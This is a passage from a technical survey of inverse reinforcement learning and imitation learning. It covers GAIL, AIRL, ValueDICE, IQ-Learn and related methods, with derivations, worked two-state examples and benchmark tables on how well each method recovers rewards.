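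The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot controlled through motor torques, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the robot's arm. In one task, the robot placed a plate in a dish rack. Guided cost learning succeeded every time after 90 sampled trajectories, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier method with a fixed sampler, never succeeded. With a cost function the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds into a cup it located by camera. Guided cost learning succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for relative entropy IRL and zero for guided cost learning with a linear cost.

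Finn and colleagues also ran an early retraining test, training a new policy from scratch on each recovered reward. On the plate task, the new policy succeeded 100 per cent of the time. On the pouring task, success fell from 84.7 per cent with the original policy to 34 per cent with the new one. The training samples came from near the controllers the algorithm had tried, so the reward was reliable only there. For the hardest tasks, Finn and colleagues suggested keeping the original policy and discarding the reward.

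### GAIL: matching occupancy measures with a classifier

Researchers often judged IRL algorithms by the policies they produced, and Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why one should then learn a reward at all. They worked out what policy results from running IRL with no restriction on the reward and then training on its output. It is the solution to a simpler-looking problem:

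maximise the policy's entropy, subject to d_π(s,a) = d_E(s,a) for every s and a,

where d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. The recovered rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of this problem, which act as prices for visiting each state-action pair. The nested loop adjusts these prices wherever the learner's visits differ from the expert's.

Exact matching is a bad aim when data are limited. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations contains almost none of the possible state-action pairs, so exact matching would forbid the learner from entering any of the others. Ho and Ermon replaced the constraint with a penalty on the difference between the two occupancy measures. Their method, usually known as GAIL, borrows this penalty from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a classifier cannot tell from real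 ones. In GAIL the generator is the policy, and the classifier, or discriminator, outputs a probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the expert. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the penalty as

max_D E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s,a))].

The best discriminator outputs d_E / (d_E + d_π), so it gives 0.75 to a pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner. With this discriminator, the penalty equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, up to constants. The divergence is zero only when the two measures are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states GAIL's full objective as this divergence minus a multiple of the policy's entropy.

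GAIL alternates between training the discriminator and updating the policy to make its behaviour harder to distinguish from the expert's. It builds on an earlier algorithm with linear cost functions, which had trained neural policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions. That algorithm relied on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, because noisy gradient estimates could otherwise make training diverge.

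GAIL keeps the guarantee that matters for imitation, which is that a learner whose occupancy measure matches the expert's earns the expert's return under any reward. But it does not recover the reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a discriminator that can no longer separate learner from expert outputs 0.5 everywhere. A new policy trained on that output would therefore receive a constant reward.

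### AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside

Also in 2016, Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine showed on paper that a discriminator could contain a reward if it had the right form. Their version classified whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the classifier overfitted easily and gave the policy little useful signal. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single transitions:

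D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

π is the current policy, and g and h are learned functions. The intention is that g becomes the reward and h absorbs the shaping term. Because π(a|s) appears in the denominator, an action needs a higher score f to count as expert-like if the learner already takes it often.

Training alternates between two updates. With the policy fixed, the discriminator update changes g and h to maximise

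E_expert[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)].

With g and h fixed, the policy update maximises the expected sum of

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s).

The equality holds because D / (1 − D) = exp(f) / π. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so this update is ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

Kang cautions that restricting the correct classifier for whole trajectories to single steps does not produce this discriminator. A true single-step classifier would have to account for how often each policy reaches the state. AIRL's version is justified because it has the right gradient and the right policy objective when the policy is soft-optimal for the current f.

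### What the exact saddle point reveals

A saddle point is a state of training in which neither player can improve by changing alone. Suppose training reaches one where the policy equals the expert's, π*, and the discriminator is the best possible. Expert and learner transitions are then indistinguishable, so D = 1/2 everywhere they go. This requires exp f = π*(a|s), and therefore

f(s,a,s') = log π*(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

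This quantity is the soft advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the soft value of the state. Kang notes that economists already extract the same information from choice frequencies. Behaviour cloning estimates the same log-probabilities without adversarial training, but it does not account for the states its policy leads to.

To get from the advantage to the reward, assume that the true reward depends only on the state and that each action has a certain outcome. The soft Bellman equation then gives

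log π*(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s),

which has the same form as AIRL's score. Write Δ = h − V and δ = g − r for the errors in the two parts. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0 for every possible transition.

If two states can both follow s, the equation implies that Δ is the same in both. If every pair of states is connected by a chain in which each state shares a predecessor with the next, Δ equals a constant c everywhere, and δ equals (1 − γ)c. AIRL has then recovered the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends or has a fixed length, but it can matter if the agent can end the task early.

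We can check this by hand if we change the two-state world so that every step that begins in B gives a reward of 1, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal expert chooses to be in B next with probability 0.71 from either state, so f must be −0.34 for transitions into B and −1.24 for transitions into A. Subtracting the values of f for the two transitions out of A gives 0.9(h(B) − h(A)) = 0.9, so h(B) exceeds h(A) by 1. Since f is the same for both transitions into B, g(B) − g(A) = h(B) − h(A) = 1, the true difference in reward.

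### Dropping each condition

Kang shows that this recovery depends on state-only rewards, deterministic dynamics, a connected transition structure and a saddle point that is reached exactly, and that the ambiguity can return if any of these conditions fails.

**State-only rewards.** If g can depend on the action, any h gives the same score when g(s,a) = log π*(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s). For example, h = 0 gives g = log π*, which only rewards copying the expert. Suppose a fault in the modified two-state world reverses the controls, so that "stay" changes the state and "move" does not. The highest learned reward is still −0.34, for choosing "move" in A or "stay" in B. An agent trained on this reward will leave B and remain in A forever, where it earns no true reward.

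Restricting g to states solves this only if the true reward depends only on the state. In the original two-state world, staying in B gives a reward of 1 and leaving gives 0. Matching the expert's choices in A then requires h(B) − h(A) to be 0.76, while matching its choices in B requires 1.87. No state-only g can reconcile these values, so AIRL can't reach the exact saddle point.

**Deterministic dynamics.** Suppose that in every state a safe action leads to M, while a gamble leads to L or R with equal probability. The expert has one probability of choosing the gamble, but AIRL gives the gamble two scores, depending on whether it leads to L or R. The two scores are equal only if h(L) = h(R), which is wrong if L and R have different true values.

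Kang describes a variant of AIRL that uses a learned model to replace h(s') with its expected value. This removes the mismatch but not all of the ambiguity. Subtracting 1 from the reward in L and adding 1 in R, with M unchanged, keeps the gamble's average the same, so the expert behaves as before even though the new reward is still state-only. If the gamble later becomes more likely to end in R, different actions can be optimal under the two rewards. Ruling this out requires transitions varied enough that only a constant Δ has the same expected next value under every action.

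**A connected transition structure.** If a courier always alternates between depots and customers, no depot shares a predecessor with a customer. The links therefore form two separate groups, and Δ can take a different constant in each. With γ = 0.9, AIRL could add 10 to the reward of every customer and −9 to that of every depot without changing the courier's behaviour. If a new rule later allows waiting at a customer's door, the recovered reward gives an extra 10 for every step of waiting. Fu and colleagues point out that letting the agent stay put in every state connects the groups, provided that it can eventually get from any state to any other.

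**An exactly reached saddle point.** If the learner still behaves differently from the expert, a fully trained discriminator with no restriction on f gives

f(s,a) = log π*(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)),

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the expert and the learner visit the state. If the expert visits a state twice as often as the learner, its score rises by log 2, or about 0.7. This bonus helps to guide the learner during training, but it reflects the learner's current habits as well as the expert's preferences. A real discriminator, with limited data and a restricted f, adds errors of its own.

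### AIRL's experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only state 0 paid a reward. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when its learned reward depended only on the state, but returned a shaped advantage when the learned reward could also depend on the action. When they changed the transition probabilities and trained again with each learned reward, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent reward did little better than random actions. Random transition matrices generally violate the assumption of deterministic dynamics, but they easily satisfy the weaker requirement on expected values. Four actions give three comparisons per state, so there are 48 equations for the 16 unknown values of Δ, and generally only a constant Δ satisfies them all.

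Two harder tests used simulated physics. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right between training and testing. Only AIRL with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. With the other rewards, the agent took the old path, which was now blocked.

In the second experiment, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled on the two remaining legs. It averaged 130.3 over five runs, while the policy copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and policies trained on rewards from the trajectory-level discriminator scored about −44. AIRL's reward captured enough of the task to produce forward movement, but the resulting score was less than half the 315.5 achieved by a policy trained on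 the true reward.

The researchers also compared the methods on imitation alone, with 50 demonstrations per task and an unchanged environment. The demonstrations came from policies trained with TRPO on the true reward, so the scores (higher is better) don't show how well the methods imitate humans.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
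| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL imitated best with a state-action reward, which carries no guarantee of transfer. This version did about as well as GAIL, so learning a reward did not have to reduce performance. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state makes it transferable, but halved the score on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A state-only reward can't directly penalize large motor forces, which may explain part of the gap.

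### The effect of a short inner loop

The maximum entropy gradient compares the expert with the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL replace that policy with the learner's current policy, which has had only a limited update. Guided cost learning can correct part of the resulting error with its importance weights. AIRL's proof assumes that the policy already maximises its objective for the current f. This is usually not true during training, so the discriminator update only approximates the likelihood gradient.

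The single-feature example from maximum entropy IRL, where the true weight was 1 and the expert's count was 6.0, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the weight has reached 1 but the policy is still the one for θ = 0.5, whose count is 3.9. The estimated gradient is then 2.1 instead of zero, so the update pushes the weight above 1. Once the policy catches up with the higher weight, later updates must bring the weight back down. Small reward steps can limit this error, but only if the policy adapts quickly enough.

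In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) identify this mismatch as a source of instability in single-loop methods. They prove convergence for a single-loop method in which the policy adapts faster than the reward. They also attribute instability in adversarial IRL to fragile approximations and sensitivity to training settings.

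A reward that changes during training is also hard to reuse. Once the policy stops making a mistake, the discriminator no longer receives examples of it, and later updates can erase the penalty. The final reward may then work for the final policy but fail to train a new one, which will start by making the old mistakes. Fu and colleagues reduced this forgetting by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. They describe this as a partial remedy.

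These methods also require a lot of interaction with the environment. On ant, swimmer and half-cheetah, AIRL used 10,000 environment steps for each policy update, so a hundred updates take a million steps. That is practical in a simulator but impossible with only a fixed log. Later methods such as ValueDICE reduced the amount of new interaction required by learning from stored data.

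## 2019 to 2025: Learning a Q-function in place of the reward

Adversarial methods train a policy and a reward side by side, and each can be out of date with respect to the other. A soft Q-function contains both. Its softmax is a policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives a reward:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

This works for any Q whatsoever. The numbers in Q always satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the reward r_Q, so the softmax of Q is always the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Suppose someone fills in the Q-values of the two-state world at random, with γ = 0.9:

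| State and action | Q | Probability under softmax | r_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.27 | −1.18 |
| A, move | 1 | 0.73 | −0.91 |
| B, stay | 2 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| B, move | 0 | 0.12 | −1.18 |

Computing a Q-function from a reward takes dozens of sweeps over the states, but computing the reward from a Q-function takes only one subtraction per action. An algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions without solving for a policy in an inner loop. The cascaded method of 2013 already computed rewards this way from a classifier's scores, but it learned the scores without regard to the rewards they implied. From 2019, researchers trained Q-networks directly for imitation.

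### SQIL: rewards of 1 and 0

In *SQIL* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and Levine skipped reward learning. Their method, soft Q imitation learning, assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated transition and 0 to every transition the learner produces. It then runs soft Q-learning on both, which requires only minor changes to standard code. The learner acts in the environment throughout, so the method is online.

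These crude rewards can still teach the learner to recover from mistakes. An action that leads back to a demonstrated state earns a reward of 0, but it gets a high Q-value because that state is valuable. Behaviour cloning has no such mechanism. SQIL beat behaviour cloning and was competitive with GAIL on a range of tasks, some with image inputs, in Atari games and the physics simulators Box2D and MuJoCo.

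The learner's effective reward changes during training. If each training batch is half demonstrations and half the learner's own transitions, the average label of a state-action pair is d_E / (d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. GAIL's optimal discriminator outputs the same ratio, so this reward is just as useless for training a new policy once the learner matches the expert. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) add in *IQ-Learn* that the same transition gets a different label depending on whether it was sampled from the demonstrations or the learner's own data. Training therefore has no single point to converge to and can become unstable near the end.

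### ValueDICE: matching the expert from stored data

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, set out to match occupancy measures without fresh samples from the learner. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(d_π/d_E) over the learner's visits. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives the identity it starts from, which in terms of the divergence is

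KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = max_x E_π[x(s,a)] − log E_E[exp x(s,a)].

E_π and E_E are averages over the two occupancy measures. The best x is log(d_π/d_E) plus a constant, so −x works as a reward for pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner. The trouble is E_π, which seems to require running the current policy after every update. ValueDICE avoids this by writing x in terms of another function ν:

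x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')], with a' drawn from π.

Along the learner's trajectories, the discounted terms cancel except for the first, which leaves E_π[x] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]. So the objective depends only on starting states and demonstrations. The policy minimises it while ν maximises it, without an explicit reward or a separate reinforcement learning step.

Estimating the objective from small training batches introduces bias in two ways. The objective contains the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a small sample's average is a biased estimate. It also contains the exponential of an average over next states. If the quantity being averaged is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the correct value is e¹, or about 2.7, but using one observed next state at a time gives about 4.2 on average. According to *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, the objective is therefore unbiased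 only in environments with deterministic transitions.

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, identify two more weaknesses in ValueDICE. When demonstrations are scarce, it mixes in samples from the learner's stored experience, which changes the problem it solves. Its change of variables also relies on an assumption about the samples that rarely holds during training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested the consequences on half-cheetah, using demonstrations from policies trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and found that ValueDICE was sensitive to the source of the demonstrations and could fail to learn the expert's policy. Sun and colleagues replaced ValueDICE's objective with an entropy-regularised one and report that their version recovers the expert's policy offline from a single trajectory.

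In *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022), Li and colleagues found that the original comparison had used a poor implementation of behaviour cloning. Its network predicted both the mean and the spread of the expert's action from shared hidden layers, and performed very badly. They replaced it with a network of the same size that predicts a single action and minimises the squared error. According to Kang's summary of their result, architecture and regularisation can account for all of ValueDICE's advantage over a strong cloning baseline. This undermines the benchmark scores as evidence for the off-policy correction, but knowledge of the dynamics may still help on tasks where good cloning fails.

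### IQ-Learn: removing the policy from the problem

IQ-Learn uses the same cancellation as ValueDICE but gets rid of the contest between the policy and the value function. It starts from the maximum entropy IRL objective as Ho and Ermon wrote it:

max_r min_π E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, and ψ is a convex penalty on the reward. The minimisation over π is the inner loop, and Garg and colleagues remove it in three steps.

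1. They replace the reward with a Q-function. For a given policy π, the inverse soft Bellman operator is

   (T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')], where V^π(s) = E_{a∼π}[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

   For a fixed policy, each Q gives exactly one reward and each reward comes from exactly one Q, so the substitution loses nothing.

2. They simplify the learner's terms. E_π[T^π Q] + H(π) is the average of V^π(s) − γV^π(s') over the learner's visits, which cancels down to (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

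3. They solve for the policy. For a fixed Q, the minimising policy is the softmax of Q, and V^π becomes the log-sum-exp V from the start of this section.

Only Q is left:

max_Q E_E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r_Q).

The change of variables simplifies the third step, because a formula gives the best policy for a given Q, whereas finding the best policy for a given reward requires solving the soft Bellman equation. Garg and colleagues prove that the problem still has a unique saddle point, the same one as the original IRL problem. The proof covers tables of Q-values, but a neural network makes the objective non-concave in its weights, as it does for the likelihood in maximum entropy deep IRL.

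The penalty they use most is the average squared reward over the expert's visits, E_E[r_Q²]/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. With this penalty, the method minimises the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures, minus the policy's entropy. Bounding the size of the reward instead gives the total variation distance, and bounding its slope gives the Wasserstein distance.

With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp is an integral that usually has no closed form, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate the softmax of Q. It uses the policy update from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard entropy-regularised algorithm. This update always moves the policy towards the softmax, whereas ValueDICE's adversarial update follows the objective's local gradient and can move the policy away from the softmax.

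Estimating the starting-state term, (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)], directly from the starting states led to overfitting, because training then adjusted V mainly in those few states. The cancellation rule shows that this term equals the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the visits of any policy from the same starting states, so IQ-Learn can estimate it from transitions instead. The online variant takes half of these transitions from the demonstrations and half from the learner's stored experience, while the offline variant takes them all from the demonstrations.

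### IQ-Learn's experiments

Garg and colleagues tested the offline variant on three small control tasks, Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander, with 1 to 15 demonstrations from a trained expert. They kept only every 20th step of each trajectory, or every 5th on LunarLander. With one trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and came close on CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. IQ-Learn clearly outperformed cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods.

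The online tests used simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The table shows average returns, with the number of demonstrations in the column headings.

| Task | Cloning, 10 | GAIL, 10 | ValueDICE, 1 | ValueDICE, 10 | IQ-Learn, 1 | IQ-Learn, 10 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1345 | 3322 | 3312 | 3399 | 3546 | 3529 | 3533 |
| Half-cheetah | 2701 | 4280 | 3836 | 4840 | 5077 | 5154 | 5098 |
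| Walker | 3730 | 4417 | 3843 | 4384 | 5134 | 5212 | 5274 |
| Ant | 2272 | 3997 | 1806 | 4507 | 4363 | 4683 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 2057 | 372 | 645 | 2001 | 5227 | 5288 | 5313 |

On every task except ant, IQ-Learn with one demonstration beat all the other methods with ten. The gap was largest on humanoid, the most complex body, where GAIL did far worse than cloning. But the setup favoured IQ-Learn in two ways. The experts were SAC policies, which fit the soft-optimal model better than a person would. The cloning scores also came from a standard software library, so they may be weak baselines of the kind *Rethinking ValueDice* warns about.

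On six Atari games, with screen images as input and 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came within 10 per cent of the expert's score on Pong, Space Invaders and Seaquest and exceeded it on Qbert. It reached 85 per cent of the expert's score on Breakout and 70 per cent on BeamRider. It needed about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random play after a million. Researchers later applied the method to text generation.

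Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn's rewards with those of classical maximum entropy IRL on a small grid. The rewards were very similar, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast because it skipped the backward pass that solves for the policy. On larger tasks, they measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

### Why the demonstrations only support cloning

The cancellation rule also shows how little of the objective concerns the reward. Applied to the expert's own visits, it says

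(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] = E_E[V(s) − γV(s')].

Substituting this into the first two terms of IQ-Learn's objective gives

E_E[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − E_E[V(s) − γV(s')] = E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q. The next-state values have disappeared, and what remains is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. It is the objective of behaviour cloning, with a Q-network supplying the action probabilities. The full objective with the χ² penalty is therefore

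max_Q E_E[log π_Q(a|s)] − E_E[r_Q(s,a)²]/(4α).

Garg and colleagues make the same substitution in their offline algorithm and note its resemblance to regularised cloning. Kang points out that adding any function c(s) to the Q-values leaves the softmax policy and its likelihood unchanged, and only adds a shaping term to the reward. The demonstrations are therefore equally likely under all of these shaped rewards, and the penalty alone determines which one is learned.

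In the two-state world, we can work out which reward it chooses. If α is very large, the penalty hardly affects the policy and only breaks the tie among rewards that fit the expert perfectly. It picks the one with the smallest average square over the expert's visits, here for an expert that starts in A:

| State and action | True reward | Reward the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −0.60 |
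| A, move | 0 | −0.40 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.38 |
| B, move | 0 | −0.82 |

The average square is 0.60 for the true reward and 0.23 for the selected one, so IQ-Learn rejects the true reward even with unlimited demonstrations. The selected reward leads to the right behavior in the original world and with the jammed door from earlier, since staying in B still earns more reward than trying to leave. But suppose the door out of A opens on only one attempt in ten, and the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero. Under the true reward, trying the door carries no penalty and may lead to B. Under the selected reward, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.40 and an expected gain of 0.34, so the agent shuts down.

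A different penalty would select a different reward. At IQ-Learn's solution with the χ² penalty, the reward is

r(s,a) = 2α(1 − d_π(s,a)/d_E(s,a)).

With the χ² divergence, the reward measures how far the learner's visits still fall short of the expert's, and its average over the expert's visits is always zero. With the reverse KL divergence that ValueDICE uses, the reward is log(d_E/d_π) up to a constant, where d_E and d_π are the expert's and learner's visit distributions. On LunarLander with one demonstration, the χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences led to similar returns, although each defines the reward differently. An analyst therefore can't use good imitation to decide which of these rewards to believe.

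The penalty still helps with imitation, because it is the only part of the offline objective that uses the dynamics. Setting γ to 0 removes the next state from the penalty, which then only keeps Q-values small. In an offline test on CartPole with one demonstration, the agent's returns fell sharply during training with γ = 0 but remained stable with γ = 0.99.

### What transitions from other policies add

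With unlimited data, replacing half of the expert's transitions with the learner's would not change the starting-state term, because the cancellation rule holds for both. With one demonstration, the replacement makes a large difference, because the learner's transitions cover states the expert never visited. Garg and colleagues also apply the penalty to the learner's transitions. A small r_Q means Q(s,a) is close to γ E[V(s')], so actions that lead back to valuable states get higher Q-values than actions that don't.

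They demonstrate this in a world with three states and episodes of 100 steps. The expert's first action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In the only demonstration, the expert reaches s₁ and never visits s₂. A cloned policy has no example of what to do in s₂, where one action returns to s₁, and it earned 54 on average. SQIL and online IQ-Learn both earned the maximum of 100 because they could try the actions in s₂ and find the one that returns to s₁.

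A fixed log of other people's trajectories could in principle supply the same information without any interaction, if it includes such recoveries. Neither source resolves the shaping ambiguity, because adding c(s) to the Q-values leaves the likelihood terms unchanged whichever policy generated the extra transitions. The extra data can only change which reward the penalty selects, since the penalty then averages over different visits.

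### Two objections to rewards from Q-functions

The objection that Swamy and colleagues raise against learning values first also applies to IQ-Learn, because its Q-function encodes the dynamics as well as the reward, and filtering the dynamics out can introduce new errors. The two-state world shows why demonstrations from several environments make this worse. In the original world, the expert's Q-value in B is 1.7 higher for staying than for moving. With the jammed door, both actions lead to B, so the difference is the reward of 1. The true reward is the same in both worlds, but no single Q-function fits both experts, so pooling their demonstrations would produce one that is wrong for each.

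Subtracting γ E[V(s')] removes the dynamics correctly if the analyst uses the right transitions for each environment and trains a separate Q-function for each, but it still leaves a different shaping term in every environment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents straightforward transfer, and suggest training an explicit reward model on the Q-function's output. They also offer a variant that learns state-only rewards and doesn't need the expert's actions. On Hopper, it scored 3465 with ten demonstrations, close to the expert's score, and 2507 with one.

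The second objection, from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, is that IQ-Learn's implicit reward is "not very accurate" because nothing strictly forces it to satisfy Bellman's equation. Taken literally, this conflicts with Kang's observation that every Q satisfies the equation for its own r_Q. They can both be right, because Kang's statement assumes exact averages over next states and an exact log-sum-exp. In practice, IQ-Learn computes Q(s,a) − γV(s') from one observed next state. With continuous actions, V also depends on a policy network that only approximates the softmax.

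Averaging over many next states would remove the noise from the reward itself, but the penalty squares each noisy value before averaging. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or one with value 10. With γ = 0.9, the squared penalty is about 20 too high, even if r_Q is exactly right on average. Training therefore favours Q-functions whose values differ little between possible next states, whether or not the true values do. This error disappears when transitions are deterministic, as they are in the MuJoCo benchmarks, so we can learn little about the error from those scores.

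### LS-IQ and RIZE: changing the penalty

The χ² reward 2α(1 − d_π/d_E) has no lower limit. If the learner often visits a pair that the expert almost never visits, the ratio is enormous and so is the negative reward. In *LS-IQ* (2023), Al-Hafez and colleagues analysed what happens when the penalty averages over an equal mixture of expert and learner samples, as IQ-Learn's own code did. With a weight c on the penalty, the best reward becomes

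r(s,a) = (d_E − d_π) / (c(d_E + d_π)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = 1, a pair that only the expert visits gets 1, a pair that only the learner visits gets −1, and a pair they visit equally gets 0.

Completing the square shows what this does to training. Up to a constant, the reward part of the objective equals

−(c/2) E_E[(r_Q − 1/c)²] − (c/2) E_π[(r_Q + 1/c)²].

So the algorithm regresses the implicit reward towards 1/c on demonstrations and −1/c on the learner's transitions. When c = 1, this is SQIL with a reward of −1 instead of 0, although Reddy and colleagues had not derived SQIL from matching distributions.

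Al-Hafez and colleagues also found a reward bias in IQ-Learn, which they correct with a modified inverse Bellman operator. The bias matters when episodes can end early, because mostly positive implicit rewards encourage the learner to prolong the episode however it behaves, while mostly negative ones encourage it to end the episode quickly. LS-IQ also clips its targets and uses a fixed target for the Q-values of expert samples. The method outperformed strong baselines, especially when the demonstrations contained no actions and a separate model had to predict them. Al-Hafez and colleagues don't yet know how much bias the fixed Q-value target introduces, or why stable training depends so heavily on it.

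Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, object that fixed targets treat every task and every state-action pair alike. Their penalty has two targets that change during training:

E_E[(r_Q − λ_E)²] + E_π[(r_Q − λ_π)²].

RIZE adjusts λ_E and λ_π to reduce the same squared errors, so each target follows the average implicit reward of its group. If each target always equaled that average, the penalty would measure only the spread of rewards within each group and wouldn't limit the gap between the groups. Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that the rewards converge to values between the two targets, but they don't prove where the targets will settle. In their experiments with ten demonstrations, rewards settled at steady values on half-cheetah and ant. RIZE also learns the full distribution of returns for each action and uses its mean as the Q-value.

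The experiments compared RIZE with SQIL, LS-IQ and IQ-Learn on four MuJoCo tasks, with three and ten demonstrations and five runs each. RIZE beat SQIL and LS-IQ, while IQ-Learn was competitive on every task except humanoid, where only RIZE reached the expert's level. On ant with three demonstrations, versions of RIZE with an adaptive target for only one group did worse and deteriorated over time.

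The humanoid result conflicts with the earlier table, in which IQ-Learn scored 5227 out of 5313 with a single demonstration. Karimi and Ebadzadeh used the official IQ-Learn code but had to adapt its settings for three demonstrations, which earlier work had not tested. One of their main comparisons plots only the best quarter of each method's episode returns, which hides failed runs. The disagreement suggests Q-function methods remain sensitive to their settings, although they avoid adversarial training.

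### Coherent soft imitation learning: cloning first

If the likelihood term amounts to cloning anyway, one can clone the expert first and calculate a reward afterwards. Watson and colleagues took this route in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023). They train a policy π by behaviour cloning and define the reward as

r(s,a) = α log(π(a|s) / p(a|s)),

where p is a uniform prior over actions and α is now the temperature. An action earns a positive reward if the cloned policy considers it more likely than chance, and a negative one otherwise. In the two-state world with α = 1, staying in B earns 0.52 and leaving it earns −1.16.

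*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning large imitation-trained policies and restates its central theorem that the learned reward is a shaped version of the true reward if the cloned policy is optimal. Watson and colleagues call the learned reward coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it. Reinforcement learning can therefore start from that policy without first unlearning it, and use further experience to correct its behavior in states where it drifts off course.

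Apart from its scale and a constant, the reward is the same soft advantage that AIRL reaches at its saddle point, so it has the same weakness when the environment changes. It also inherits the errors of the cloned policy. In states the demonstrations don't cover, a policy that spread its probability evenly would give every action a reward of zero, which would encourage the agent to return to familiar states. A network that assigned high probability to the wrong actions there would instead reward those actions.

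## 2021 to 2026: What proofs and retraining tests say about recovered rewards

Q-function methods could compute a reward with little computation, but a penalty in the training objective determined which of many equivalent rewards they recovered. From 2021, theorists worked out what extra evidence would single out one reward, how badly a wrong assumption about the expert can distort it, and how much data is needed to recover it reliably. Experimenters use a cruder check, the retraining test, in which they train a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward and score its performance.

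### Two experts with the same reward

The shaping ambiguity arises because a Q-value mixes the reward now with the value of the next state. An expert who discounts the future more heavily gives the second part less weight, so comparing two such experts can separate the parts. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics reveal that reward up to an added constant, provided that their environments differ enough. The environments do not differ enough if two non-constant functions w and w̃ satisfy

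w(s) − γ E[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action,

where the tilde marks the second expert's environment. Each side is a shaping term. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition, identification fails if shaping the reward separately in each environment can produce the same function.

The two-state world passes this test. With γ = 0.9, the expert moves from A 66.5 per cent of the time and stays in B 84.4 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.5, the same reward gives 58.6 and 79.4 per cent. Let D be V(B) − V(A) for the patient expert and D̃ the same difference for the impatient one. The softmax policy gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'), and both experts must yield the same reward differences:

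r(A,move) − r(A,stay) = 0.686 − 0.9D = 0.348 − 0.5D̃

r(B,stay) − r(A,stay) = 0.924 + 0.1D = 0.652 + 0.5D̃

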